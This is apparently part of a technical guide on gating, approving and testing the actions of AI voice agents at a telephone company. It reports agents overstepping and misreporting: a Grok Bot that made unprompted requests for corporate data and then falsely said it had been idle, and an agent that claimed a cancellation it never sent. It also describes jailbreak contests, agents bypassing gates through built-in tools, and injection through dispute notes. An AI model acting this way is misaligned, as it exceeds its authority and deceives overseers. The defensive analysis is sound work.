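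The log needs two entries for every tool call that the gate allows, one for the gate's decision and one for the tool's reply. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between producing a tool call, sending it, and establishing what happened afterwards. The billing system, for example, may reject or lose a credit that the gate allowed. Kodathala's gate also puts a fingerprint of each log entry into the next one, which exposes later edits and deletions. Somebody who controlled the whole log could still rewrite it without detection, unless the company kept a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

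The utility benchmark includes a gate of this kind, which blocks access to any account until the caller has given a matching account number, name and third detail. After that, every tool works on the verified account, whatever account number the model supplies, so a later mishearing can't move the call to another customer. If the details don't match, the checking tool returns only the number of attempts left, so the model can't reveal which detail was wrong, although it could still make something up.

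Agents followed this access rule on 99.0% of calls but made the right account changes on only 54.8%. The first figure slightly overstates the gate's usefulness because it also counts calls where the agent never verified anybody and did nothing. The second reflects a limit of any gate, which can stop a wrong credit but can't make the agent issue the right one.

### The telephone company's policy

The company can write its policy as a table of three states: unverified, verified and approved. Every call starts as unverified and becomes verified when the code or app confirmation matches an account. Approval covers one action, such as a $60 credit, once the right person has accepted it.

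| Tool | Unverified | Verified | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log a dispute or transfer the call | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Read the account | Refuse | Allow, within the grant | Allow, within the grant |
| Credit up to $25 in total | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Credit above $25 | Refuse | Hold for staff | Allow once, for the approved amount |
| Change the contact address | Refuse | Hold for the customer's confirmation in the app | Allow once, for the confirmed address |

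The gate keeps the state in its own storage, so nothing anyone says can change it. Approval of one action must not count as approval of another. If an employee approves the $60 credit, the address change stays as restricted as before.

The grant narrows the verified column further. The hold applies only when Maria herself asks for an address change. If her agent asks for one, the gate refuses outright and sends no notification, so Maria can't approve the change by mistake.

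The company can also use the bill to catch mishearing. A credit for a disputed charge should never exceed the charge, so if the model hears "nineteen" as "ninety", the gate can reject the $90 credit without involving an employee. The gate can't catch an amount misheard as lower, since a $16 credit on a $60 charge is plausible.

### Rules fixed in advance

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a gate whose rules don't depend on the conversation. Each agent has a signed document, its passport, which lists the kinds of action it may take and limits such as a maximum amount per payment. A separate policy for each kind of action states which details a request must include and when to refuse it. A refund request, for example, must include the amount, the currency and a reason code.

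The gate first checks that the passport is active and covers the action, and that a policy exists for that action. It then checks that the agent's operator has proved its identity well enough, and tries each refusal rule in turn. If none applies, it allows the request, or sends it to a person if the passport requires approval. The gate uses no language model, so the same request with the same passport always gets the same answer.

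Uchibeke's company, APort, tested the gate with a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. By March 2026 the contest had produced 4,437 gate decisions in 1,151 sessions. On the easiest level, where the passport allowed almost any recipient and large amounts, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. The model refused to request a transfer in about a quarter of the attempts, and the gate stopped only five of the rest. On the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

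The contest shows convincingly that talking to the model doesn't change the gate's decision. Its comparison of the two levels is much weaker evidence for anything else:

- Players chose their own level, and the hardest attracted more persistent ones. Uchibeke acknowledges that this was not a randomised trial.
- The contest contained no honest customers, so it can't show how many legitimate transfers the strict policy would have blocked.
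- The paper describes the strict policy in two ways. In one place the agent has no permitted actions and a limit of $0, and in another it may pay approved recipients within a limit. Under the first description, a transfer could succeed only if the gate broke.
- The paper reports success rates only for the two extremes, while a real company's policy usually lies between them.

The telephone company's policy is in that middle ground because it allows credits of up to $25. The contest doesn't show how often callers could talk the agent into a $25 credit that the company didn't owe.

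The published software for the first version of the Open Agent Passport doesn't yet include the step that passes a request to a person, so the telephone company in Maria's call would have to build the hold on the $60 credit itself. The gate also checks each tool call separately, so the agent could still issue several small credits instead of one large one. A draft of the next version adds running totals.

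### Limits drawn from the request

Fixed rules allow the same credits on every call, even when the call is about something else. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) adds a layer that limits the agent to what the user has just asked for. Software turns the request into a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted kinds of action, the records and amounts they may involve, and an expiry time. The gate hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover and checks the details of every tool call against it. The certificate can only narrow what the company's fixed rules allow, so a mistake in it can't give the agent a permission that those rules withhold.

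In 306 trials with three open models, this layer ran on top of OpenPort, an existing gate that turns risky changes into drafts for a person to review. In the 198 trials that contained an attack or an ambiguous request, the system carried out no unsafe actions but accepted 40 unsafe drafts. The lack of unsafe actions is probably due mostly to OpenPort, since it also let none through on its own in a separate test of 176 tasks.

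The weak point was the certificate, which a language model wrote. The models identified the kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases but the exact records in only 18% to 58%. Many of the unsafe drafts specified a larger amount than the user had requested, and passed because the certificate contained no usable limit.

None of the 108 honest requests went through directly. A third became drafts for review, and most of the others failed because the model wrote a malformed tool call. Newer models would probably do better on both counts, since these three were well behind the strongest available. In a separate test of 54 attacks per model, hiding tools lowered the share of unsafe requests from 50–93% to 44–70%, and only the check on each request's details stopped the rest.

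The telephone company can use this design without its weakest part. Zhu and Wang accept only an authenticated message from the user as the basis for a certificate. Maria's selection in the app qualifies, but the calling agent's speech on the phone doesn't. When she picked the $60 charge and chose to let an assistant dispute it, she specified the account, the charge and the deadline in a form that software can read, so no model has to interpret her request.

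### A gate on a separate machine

If a gate runs inside the agent's software, an attacker who gains control of that software could switch the gate off or rewrite its rules. Kodathala's aiAuthZ puts the gate, its rules and the passwords for the systems it protects on a separate machine that the agent cannot access.

It also ties every tool call to a person. The user's device signs each message, and the gate rejects duplicates and any message more than five minutes old. The agent must attach the identifier of the latest verified message to each tool call. Claiming to be the account's owner in a message has no effect, because the gate identifies the sender only by the signature.

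Kodathala tested how much this identity check helps, using nine cases based on a published study of attacks on AI agents. The complete design blocked all nine, while rules like the Open Agent Passport's, which don't check the user, blocked four. The other five involved a tool that the owner may use but the attacker may not, and rules that look only at the action can't distinguish between the two people. Kodathala used his own simplified version of the rival design, so the result is weak evidence about the actual product. The same principle applies to the telephone company, where Maria may read her bill but a stranger may not.

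A phone caller can't sign spoken sentences, so the telephone company has to verify the call as a whole. Once the caller enters the correct keypad code, the gate marks the phone call as verified, and the agent's software adds the phone call's identifier to every tool call. This is weaker than a signature on each message, because somebody else can take over the line after the check. Having the caller confirm important actions in the app, shortly before they happen, restores most of the protection for those actions.

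For most small companies, I expect separate credentials to matter more than a separate machine. It is easy to have both, though, since the machine that runs the gate can also hold the passwords.

### Delay within a spoken turn

Callers can notice pauses that would go unnoticed in a web chat. The Open Agent Passport's online service took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 requests, excluding network time. The fastest system in the utility benchmark took a median of 1.62 seconds to reply, so one check would add about 3% to that delay. Kodathala reports at most 0.03 milliseconds for aiAuthZ, which is too short to include a trip between two machines.

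Checks that rely on a language model are far slower. The slowest 5% of Zhu and Wang's trials took more than 10 seconds with the fastest model and more than 50 seconds with the slowest, though these times include the model's own planning. Few callers would wait that long in silence. The telephone company should therefore use plain rules during the call and leave any model-based review until after it.

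Some voice models can produce tool calls while the caller is still speaking, according to *Voice Agents*, and callers often correct themselves halfway through a sentence. The gate can let the agent look up the bill early, since a lookup changes nothing, but it should hold any credit until the caller has finished speaking.

The agent should also wait for the result before announcing it. In VAmoS Bench, one agent told a caller it had cancelled a card replacement when it had not sent the request. Callers can't detect such false claims. In the utility benchmark, simulated callers considered their goal met on 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those calls had failed. For credits, the telephone company can avoid the problem by playing a fixed sentence, such as "We have credited $20 to your account", with the amount taken from the billing system's reply.

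### Reading details back and keying in digits

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested voice agents that phoned simulated customers, half of whom were deliberately difficult, to collect missing details and enter them in a database. The agents' first attempt was wrong for 42% to 69% of the details, depending on the provider. A text version of the same agent completed every task, so the problem was in hearing what customers said.

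When the instructions set out a fixed procedure of spelling, reading back, correcting and confirming, the share of tasks completed rose by 15 to 37 percentage points. The procedure added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. Read-back does not reliably fix errors, though. When agents chose their own method, they corrected only 24% to 37% of the errors they checked, and often repeated the mistake or replaced it with a new one.

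The read-back can go wrong too. *EVA-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent may record the right result and still misread a confirmation code aloud. Ray and Barres found a clear speech defect in 2% to 4% of agents' utterances. For important changes, the company can have ordinary software, rather than the model, read out the stored value and ask the caller to press 1 to confirm. The gate then checks a key press instead of the model's report that the caller agreed.

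Keypad entry avoids speech recognition. Each key sends a distinct pair of tones or a digital message, which the phone system decodes and can pass to the gate without the model seeing it. This suits account numbers and Maria's eight-digit code. It matters most for the code because the company locks it after three wrong attempts, and recognition errors alone could lock out an honest caller.

Keypads are a poor way to enter names and addresses, and awkward for people who are driving or can't easily press small buttons. The agent should offer speech as a fallback and check each detail as the caller gives it. In Ray and Barres's tests of calls with several details, checking each one and allowing another try raised the share of fully correct calls from 64% to 82%. The customer can type a new contact address in the app, where the confirmation has to take place anyway.

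### How gates fail

The simplest failure is misuse of an allowed tool. If the caller invents a complaint about a correct charge, a $20 credit passes every rule in the table. The gate checks the caller's identity and the amount, but can't verify the complaint. A company can reduce this misuse by requiring a reason that software can verify, such as a duplicate charge on the bill, and by limiting total credits.

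Free text needs similar care because an unverified caller is allowed to log a dispute, and so can put their own words into the company's records. If an AI assistant later summarises those records for staff, it may treat the caller's words as instructions. The assistant needs its own gate and should treat dispute notes as untrusted text.

A gate can also fail when the agent has a route to the same action that bypasses the gate. Kodathala connected two agent systems to a gate but left their built-in tools switched on. The models used those tools to perform the sensitive action and never consulted the gate. Developers can address this by removing overlapping tools, cutting the agent's other network connections, and keeping all passwords on the gate's side.

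New features can also create routes around a limit. Suppose the telephone company gives its answering agent a new tool for promotional discounts. A discount of $5 a month for a year is worth $60, and the agent could use it to settle Maria's dispute without requesting a credit. Whoever adds a tool has to check which existing limits it could get around. Transferring the call is another route, since a caller can try the same story on an employee. If the employee's software allows unlimited credits, the $25 rule no longer applies after the transfer.

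Overly strict rules can also block honest callers. On a set of banking tasks, Kodathala's gate allowed payments only to known recipients and blocked all seven attacker-directed actions that the models attempted. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Zhu and Wang found the same trade-off when they re-scored their trials under stricter rules. Those rules removed all 40 unsafe drafts but cut the honest ones from 36 to 15.

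The more details an identity check requires, the more likely a voice agent is to mishear at least one. When Ray and Barres's agents had to collect three details, they got all three right on only 53% of calls, even though they got each one right about three times in four. The utility benchmark requires three details before it opens an account, as do many real companies. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that agents in telecom call logs often misheard phone numbers that customers had given in the requested format, which led to repeated questions and more transfers to staff.

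Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) found in *τ-Voice* that with accented callers, one provider's agent lost 38% of its performance on clean audio, while another's was barely affected. A rule that locks the account after three mismatches would therefore lock out some customers because of how they speak.

These experiments probably understate the cost, because Ray and Barres's simulated customer spells accurately and answers every question. Real people hang up, and a company that counts only blocked fraud will wrongly conclude that its checks are working well. The telephone company's policy at least lets every unverified caller log a dispute.

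## Deciding when a person must approve

When the answering agent requests a $60 credit for Maria, the gate holds the request until someone accepts or refuses it. The telephone company has to decide beforehand which requests to hold and who may answer them. Holding too few lets mistakes and fraud through, but holding too many is also dangerous because people stop reading a stream of routine requests.

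### Choosing which actions to hold

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Software blocks the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds confidence as a criterion. Its rule sends an action to a person if the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or it costs more than a set budget.

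An answering agent's own confidence is a poor guide, since the model can't tell when it has misheard an amount. The telephone company should ask how sure it is of the caller instead, using the records that its gate already relies on. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that policy should settle what counts as high impact, tool by tool, so that the model doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request. For the telephone company, that gives a table like this:

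| Action | Worst loss | Can the company undo it? | Evidence about the caller | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log a dispute | A few minutes of staff time | Yes | None | Nobody |
| Credit up to $25 in total | $25 | Yes, on the next bill | Valid code or app confirmation | Nobody |
| Credit above $25 | The amount | Usually, unless the customer has left | Valid code or app confirmation | One employee |
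| Credit above $500 | The amount | Usually, unless the customer has left | Valid code or app confirmation | Two employees |
| Change the contact address | Control of the account | Only partly, since it can't recall mail already sent | The customer, not an agent | The customer, in the app |

The $500 row is a suggested addition to the company's policy.

An approval step can't make up for weak identification. If an unverified caller asks for $60, the gate should refuse the request instead of passing it to staff, because an employee would see a plausible dispute about a real charge and might well approve it. The agent also shouldn't use the approval queue to get missing facts. *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of 156 scenarios for testing when agents should ask first, separates asking for permission from asking for information. If the answering agent doesn't know which of two charges Maria disputes,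 it should ask the caller.

The company can set the limit above which a person must approve a credit by estimating when a review prevents more loss than it costs. The expected loss prevented is the amount of the credit, times the share of requests that are wrong, times the share of wrong requests that the reviewer catches. Suppose an employee costs $30 an hour, so a 90-second review costs 75 cents, and 3% of credit requests are wrong. A review is then worth its cost for credits above about $33 if reviewers catch 76% of the wrong requests, but only above about $180 if they catch 14%. Both catch rates come from experiments described below, and the gap between them suggests that improving the reviews matters more than fine-tuning the limit.

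The estimate leaves out the customer's wait and the honest requests that reviewers refuse, both reasons to set a higher limit. But callers who learn the limit will ask for amounts just below it, which is a reason to set it lower. The example company's $25 is a reasonable place to start.

### Customer, employee or two employees

Whoever knows the fact an action depends on should approve it. Only Maria knows whether she wants her bills sent to a new address, so an employee's approval of that change proves little. A $60 credit to Maria needs the company's approval, because only the company can confirm that it owes her the money, and her own approval is no evidence that it does.

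A settlement needs approval from both the company and the customer. Maria told her agent to accept nothing on her behalf, so if the company offers $40 to close the dispute, an employee must approve the payment and Maria must accept the offer. The company's software should record these approvals separately because they cover different facts.

Two-person approval means that two employees judge the same fact. It suits cases where one employee could profit from the decision or a skilled caller might persuade one employee, such as when a customer without a smartphone asks staff to change the address on their account. If each employee missed 24% of requests that should be refused, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 6%. In practice the second employee tends to trust the first, so the real figure is higher. The company can limit this by hiding the first employee's answer until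 the second has answered, and by barring whoever submitted the request from approving it. A second approver doubles the staff time, so the company should keep this check for rare actions where a mistake would do serious harm.

### What makes an approval valid

The approver has to see the exact action and amount. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the screen matters. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an AI agent, 12 each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

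| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

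Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The gain from rearranging them is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

Earlier steps matter because a request can be harmless alone and wrong in context. In one of the scenarios, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and only the file's history shows the problem. At the telephone company, a $40 credit for Maria looks fine unless she has already received $60 for the same charge.

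The employee's screen for the original dispute could therefore read, "Credit $60.00 for a $60.00 charge. Credits already given for this charge: none. Caller: an AI assistant, using a code that the account holder created on 3 December." The company's software should take every item from its own records, because if the answering agent wrote the summary, a caller who misled the agent would also mislead the employee.

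An approval should cover only the action the person approved. Hossain and colleagues cite work showing that an agent can carry out a different action from the one the user approved. The telephone company can prevent this with the single-use credential described earlier, which fails if the agent changes the account or amount. Past approvals shouldn't count towards new ones either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, people who keep clicking "allow" may be tired or under pressure to deliver, so their clicks are not evidence that they want the system to decide for them next time.

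According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, Grok Bot users can press "Always allow" to save a rule that lets similar actions run without asking. The telephone company can't see which rules a customer has saved. If Maria's agent says that she has approved a $40 settlement, it may be relying on a rule she saved weeks ago for something else.

The approval also has to come through a channel the agent doesn't control. An agent that can read Maria's email can click a confirmation link in it, and one that can read her texts can reply to them. Staff should likewise approve credits on their own logged-in screens.

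Finally, silence has to count as refusal, so every request needs a time limit. On a call, two or three minutes is about as long as anyone will wait. If no employee answers by then, the agent can log the dispute and promise to call back. Grok Bot's approval requests expire after 30 minutes if they come from background work, while those from a chat have no time limit. Either way, the bot does nothing until the user answers.

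### A spoken "yes" and a request on the phone

A spoken "yes" on the call doesn't show that Maria approved, although asking her there would be simpler. When a calling agent is on the line, the "yes" comes from software that may be trying to finish its task, and Maria may not know that anyone asked. Even if the voice sounds like hers, it may be a copy, and a recording would show what was said but not who said it. Khoury (2026), in *NIST Is Right*, points out that everything an agent does after a faked approval can still look valid. Khoury works for Pindrop, which sells software for detecting voice fraud, but the cloned voices described earlier support the point. The answer also has to pass through a speech recogniser and a model before it reaches the gate, and either may mistake a voice on the television for the caller's.

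A request sent to the customer's own phone avoids these problems. The OpenID Foundation's standard for this is CIBA, short for Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, separate the device on which a request begins from the device on which the customer approves it. Their first example is a call-centre employee who wants to authenticate a caller. If Maria herself phones to change her address, it works like this:

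1. The company's call software sends its login server a request that identifies Maria, states the permission needed and includes a short message for her to read.
2. The server checks the request and immediately returns a random identifier for it, along with its lifetime. In the standard's example the request lasts 120 seconds.
3. The server contacts Maria's phone. She unlocks the app, reads the request, and accepts or refuses it.
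4. Meanwhile, the call software either asks the server for the result, every five seconds unless told otherwise, or waits for the server to report it.
5. If Maria accepts, the server issues a token and the identifier stops working. If she refuses, the software receives the error "access_denied". If time runs out, it receives "expired_token".

The gate treats both errors as a refusal, so an unanswered request never changes the address.

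The standard makes the short message optional and describes it as a way to link the two devices. The published example is just a code, "W4SCT". The answering agent could read the code aloud, and Maria could check that the same code appears on her screen. This guards against a mix-up but not against a thief whose accomplice is on the phone to Maria, so the screen should also describe the request, as with the in-app identity confirmation. ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital-identity service, makes the message mandatory in its version of the standard and requires it to state the purpose in words. The standard calls for a short message, so a full postal address may be too long, but it also allows extra fields that can carry the rest.

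CIBA also has to stop strangers from triggering requests. Otherwise, anyone who knows Maria's phone number could call the company repeatedly and make her phone buzz until she taps "Accept" to stop it. The standard offers an optional user code, a secret that the caller must supply before the server sends anything. A company whose callers include software should be stricter than Fernandez and colleagues advised in 2021, when they wrote that call centres which recognise customers by caller ID typically don't need the code. But Maria shouldn't give an agent a permanent secret. The telephone company can instead require the one-time reference code that she creates in the app, and limit the number of requests it sends to any customer in a day.

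### The NewCore case

In a case from November 2026, a time limit stopped an AI agent that its users couldn't stop. NewCore, a security company, gives its employees Grok Bot accounts connected to the company's email, calendars and other tools. Each request to those tools passes through NewCore's own gateway. When policy requires approval, the gateway holds the request, notifies the employee on their phone, and refuses it if the employee doesn't approve within three minutes.

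NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) reports that two Grok Bots made 31 unprompted requests over five days. The gateway blocked all the requests, so the bots never reached the data. BuzzArena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation* reports that one employee had asked a bot to look at the calendar, and that the bot tried to read it again hours later without being asked, at 6:50 p.m. and 7:40 p.m.

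NewCore then set up a second bot on another employee's account. The employee gave it real work, approved each read from the phone, and turned down the bot's four offers to set up recurring tasks in one afternoon. The bot answered, "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins," according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*. At 7:46 the next morning it tried to open the employee's calendar, and by about noon it had made 12 requests to services including Gmail, Slack, GitHub and Notion. When the employee asked what it had been doing, it said it had been idle.

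xAI told NewCore that the requests came from a built-in feature, proactive check-ins, in which the company's servers wake the bot to look for useful work. Users and administrators had no way to switch it off. xAI added a setting on 12 November, eight days after NewCore reported the problem, but left the feature on by default. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) notes that the bot does ask permission before it changes anything in an app. All 31 requests were attempts to read data, according to Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*, although the connected apps also allowed sending and editing.

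NewCore sells the gateway that it credits with catching the requests, and it advises other companies to put one in the same place. Its logs cover only its own employees' accounts, but xAI confirmed the behaviour, so the main facts are not in doubt. Saying the bot was "told to stop" could mislead, though. Social Mag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d'un salarié* explains that the employee had refused recurring tasks, and the check-ins were a separate feature that those refusals didn't affect. The bot's denial was false, probably because the check-ins didn't appear in the history it could read.

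That makes the case more useful to the telephone company, because nobody had to attack or trick the bot. A refusal in conversation didn't reach the part of the system that made the requests. Some requests arrived while an employee's laptop was closed, so a gate that allowed anything the employee didn't object to would have let them through. But the gate also sent employees notifications about requests they had no reason to expect, and they could tap "approve" by mistake each time.

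### How often people say yes

The best recent figures on how often people approve an AI's requests come from software development, where coding agents ask permission before they run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier that year, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate isn't alarming in itself.

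To test whether people notice harmful requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. Employees handling real accounts might do better, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also compared the testers with an automated reviewer that it sells.

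Fatigue can't fully explain why people approve actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved those seven 40% of the time, and 18 prompts are hardly enough to tire anyone. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone did. Without that action, the approval rate was 32%. About a third of these participants let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and about a third let it read private messages.

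People also turn off approval prompts when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all approval prompts.

### Three ways to reduce the load

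The company can ask for approval less often if it sets rules in advance, but this works much less well when the rules let people put off the decision. In Yan's study, some participants wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet the assistant carried out more unrequested actions, because participants approved 67% of the ones they were asked about. Yan added some people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A telephone company is better placed than Yan's participants to make firm rules. It can refuse every address change that an agent requests, allow every verified credit up to $25, and ask only about the rest. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always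 allow" settings save effort by quietly widening what the system trusts, so the company should give each such rule an owner and a total limit.

Another remedy is to group the approvals. Some coding agents ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single prompts. They evidently read plans more closely, though many probably reject a plan for its quality rather than its safety. Grouping would help the telephone company most after a billing error. If 300 customers have the same wrong $60 charge, an employee could approve one list of accounts with one amount, and the gate would check each credit against the list. The employee could miss a bad item in a long list, so the list should contain only accounts on which the billing system confirms the error.

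Automated review means that a separate model judges each action before it happens. Claude Code's version sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue its case. The published error rates are fairly consistent, considering how different the tests were:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
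| Claude Code, 52 real actions that went too far | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code, the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | Missed 11% |
| Claude Code, attacks written by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, after improvements | Missed 7% |
| Hossain and colleagues' monitor, 120 steps that broke the user's instructions | Missed 10.8% |

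The 17% figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier approval or a vague instruction as consent. No comparable figures exist for billing credits, where the warning signs are different.

Anthropic's figures also show that a tired person adds little to such a reviewer. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the reviewer blocked 937, and the testers blocked only 6 of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. A reviewer also helps little if it only passes its doubts on to a person. The one in Yan's study flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved them 46% of the time. A reviewer should therefore refuse the clearest cases itself. Claude Code's reviewer does this, and hands control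 back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

None of the vendors presents automated review as sufficient. Anthropic recommends that people also check high-stakes changes, and xAI says its version should complement narrow permissions, not replace them. At the telephone company, a model could review small credits after each call. It could also check held requests before they reach an employee and point out any mismatch between the complaint and the bill. The employee should still decide on credits above $25.

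### How many staff it takes

Suppose the company receives 10,000 calls a day and 4% of them lead to a request that an employee must approve. At 90 seconds each, those 400 approvals take ten staff hours a day.

The 90 seconds include opening the account, finding the charge and recording a reason, as well as making the decision, which took 33 to 39 seconds on the fuller screens in Hossain's experiment. Software that puts the bill and earlier credits on the same screen would shorten the review. Cutting it to 45 seconds would save five hours a day, but this would not be worthwhile if employees did it by reading less.

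Ten hours of work takes more than one and a quarter full-time employees to cover because calls don't arrive evenly. If 15% of them come in the busiest hour, staff must handle 60 approvals in that hour, which is 90 minutes of work. Two employees could just keep up, but under the standard formula for call-centre queues (Erlang C) the average request would wait almost two minutes for review. Many requests would exceed a three-minute limit and fail only because staff were busy. With three employees, the average wait falls to about 14 seconds.

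Fatigue also makes the rota harder to plan. An employee who does nothing but approvals reaches the fiftieth after 75 minutes. By their fiftieth approval, Anthropic's testers were catching one dangerous command in 20. Spreading the work among employees who also take calls is safer. The company can also occasionally add known bad requests to the queue to see who notices.

Staffing costs can help the company set the limit. Suppose that 100 of the 400 daily requests are for credits between $25 and $40, averaging $33. Raising the limit to $40 would save two and a half staff hours a day, or $75 at the wage assumed above, but the company would lose about $75 a day in wrong credits that a good reviewer would have caught. If its reviewers catch only one wrong request in seven, as the testers did, that loss falls to about $14, and keeping the current limit means paying $75 a day for approvals that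 miss most wrong requests.

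## Testing the controls and withdrawing access

The codes, tokens, gates and approval steps have to work together on a live call, and the telephone company can test this by phoning its own agent. It needs test callers who play honest customers, customers' agents and thieves, and a copy of the billing system so that mistakes don't affect real accounts.

### What to measure

| Step | Test call | Measure |
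|---|---|---|
| Identity check | A caller with no code, a guessed code or another customer's code | Share of impostors accepted |
| Identity check | Maria, or her agent with a valid code | Share of genuine callers refused, counted separately for people and agents |
| Gate and approval | A verified caller who wants $60 without approval, or a new address | Share of forbidden actions completed |
| Whole call | A verified caller who is owed $20 | Share of permitted tasks completed |
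| Whole call | The same honest calls with the checks on and off | Seconds added to the typical call and to the slowest 5% |

A company should report how many genuine callers its system refuses alongside how many impostors it accepts, because a system that refuses everybody accepts no impostors. Similarly, a model that loses track of what people ask for has few chances to break a rule. In *μ-Bench*, a voice model called Freeze-Omni completed none of its tasks but scored 76% for respecting permissions and privacy.

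The design lets through an impostor who has stolen a valid code, so a test of this case should check whether the impostor can do anything beyond arguing for a credit to Maria's own account.

Testers should read the results from the billing system's ledger, because the agent's own log can be wrong. Meyer and colleagues audited 228 of their simulated utility calls and found logs with missing tool results and results timestamped before the requests that produced them. Testers should also make the copy of the billing system fail occasionally. *Voice Agents* notes that simulated tools don't fully reproduce the timeouts, garbled replies and half-finished changes of real services.

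Timing should be measured separately because transcripts don't show it. In *Inquesto Score*, Baali and Raj (2026) ran 306 simulated calls to each of 13 versions of a billing-support agent. They counted a call as failed if a reply took more than three seconds or the agent repeatedly talked over the caller. A third of the failed calls failed for those reasons alone. One version, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 26% but would have scored 66% if judged on transcripts, though a slow connection to the model probably contributed to the gap.

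### How many test calls are enough

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, and after 3,000 it could be as high as about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a close estimate of this upper limit. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

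If thieves make 20 attempts a day, a 1% failure rate lets one through every five days, and a 0.1% rate one every 50 days. The larger test is cheap. The agents in the utility benchmark cost between 5 and 63 cents a call, so 3,000 calls would cost roughly $160 to $1,900, before phone charges and the cost of the simulated callers.

The arithmetic assumes independent trials, but 300 repeats of one script in one voice mostly show how the agent handles that script. A single run of each script isn't enough either, because the same agent can pass a task and then fail it. In the utility benchmark, the typical system both passed and failed 45 of 100 tasks across three repeats. In *EVA-Bench*, the share of scenarios that a system passed at least once exceeded the share it passed every time by a median of 44 percentage points. The telephone company should therefore vary the customer, the voice, the phone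 line, the wording and the size of the disputed charge, and repeat each combination a few times.

Genuine callers will sometimes be refused, so the company needs to estimate how often. If the true refusal rate is about 5%, 300 calls will measure it to within about 2.5 percentage points. The company needs that many calls from each group of speakers it wants to compare. In Baali and Raj's tests, the lowest pass rate among four groups was up to 15 percentage points below the reference group's.

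### Attackers who adapt

An agent that passes a fixed test script may still fail when a thief tries something else. If the controls fail at random on one call in 1,000, a thief whose software makes 1,000 calls has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If a particular phrase causes the failure, a thief who finds it can reuse it on every call.

The simulated callers in the newest benchmarks are better than scripts, but they don't learn from one call to the next. In the bank test run by Meyer and colleagues, a refused caller could repeat the demand or ask for a supervisor, but had no memory of earlier calls. Baali and Raj plan to add a cloned-voice attack to their next version. The Open Agent Passport contest was closer to real conditions because players could keep trying new approaches to win a prize.

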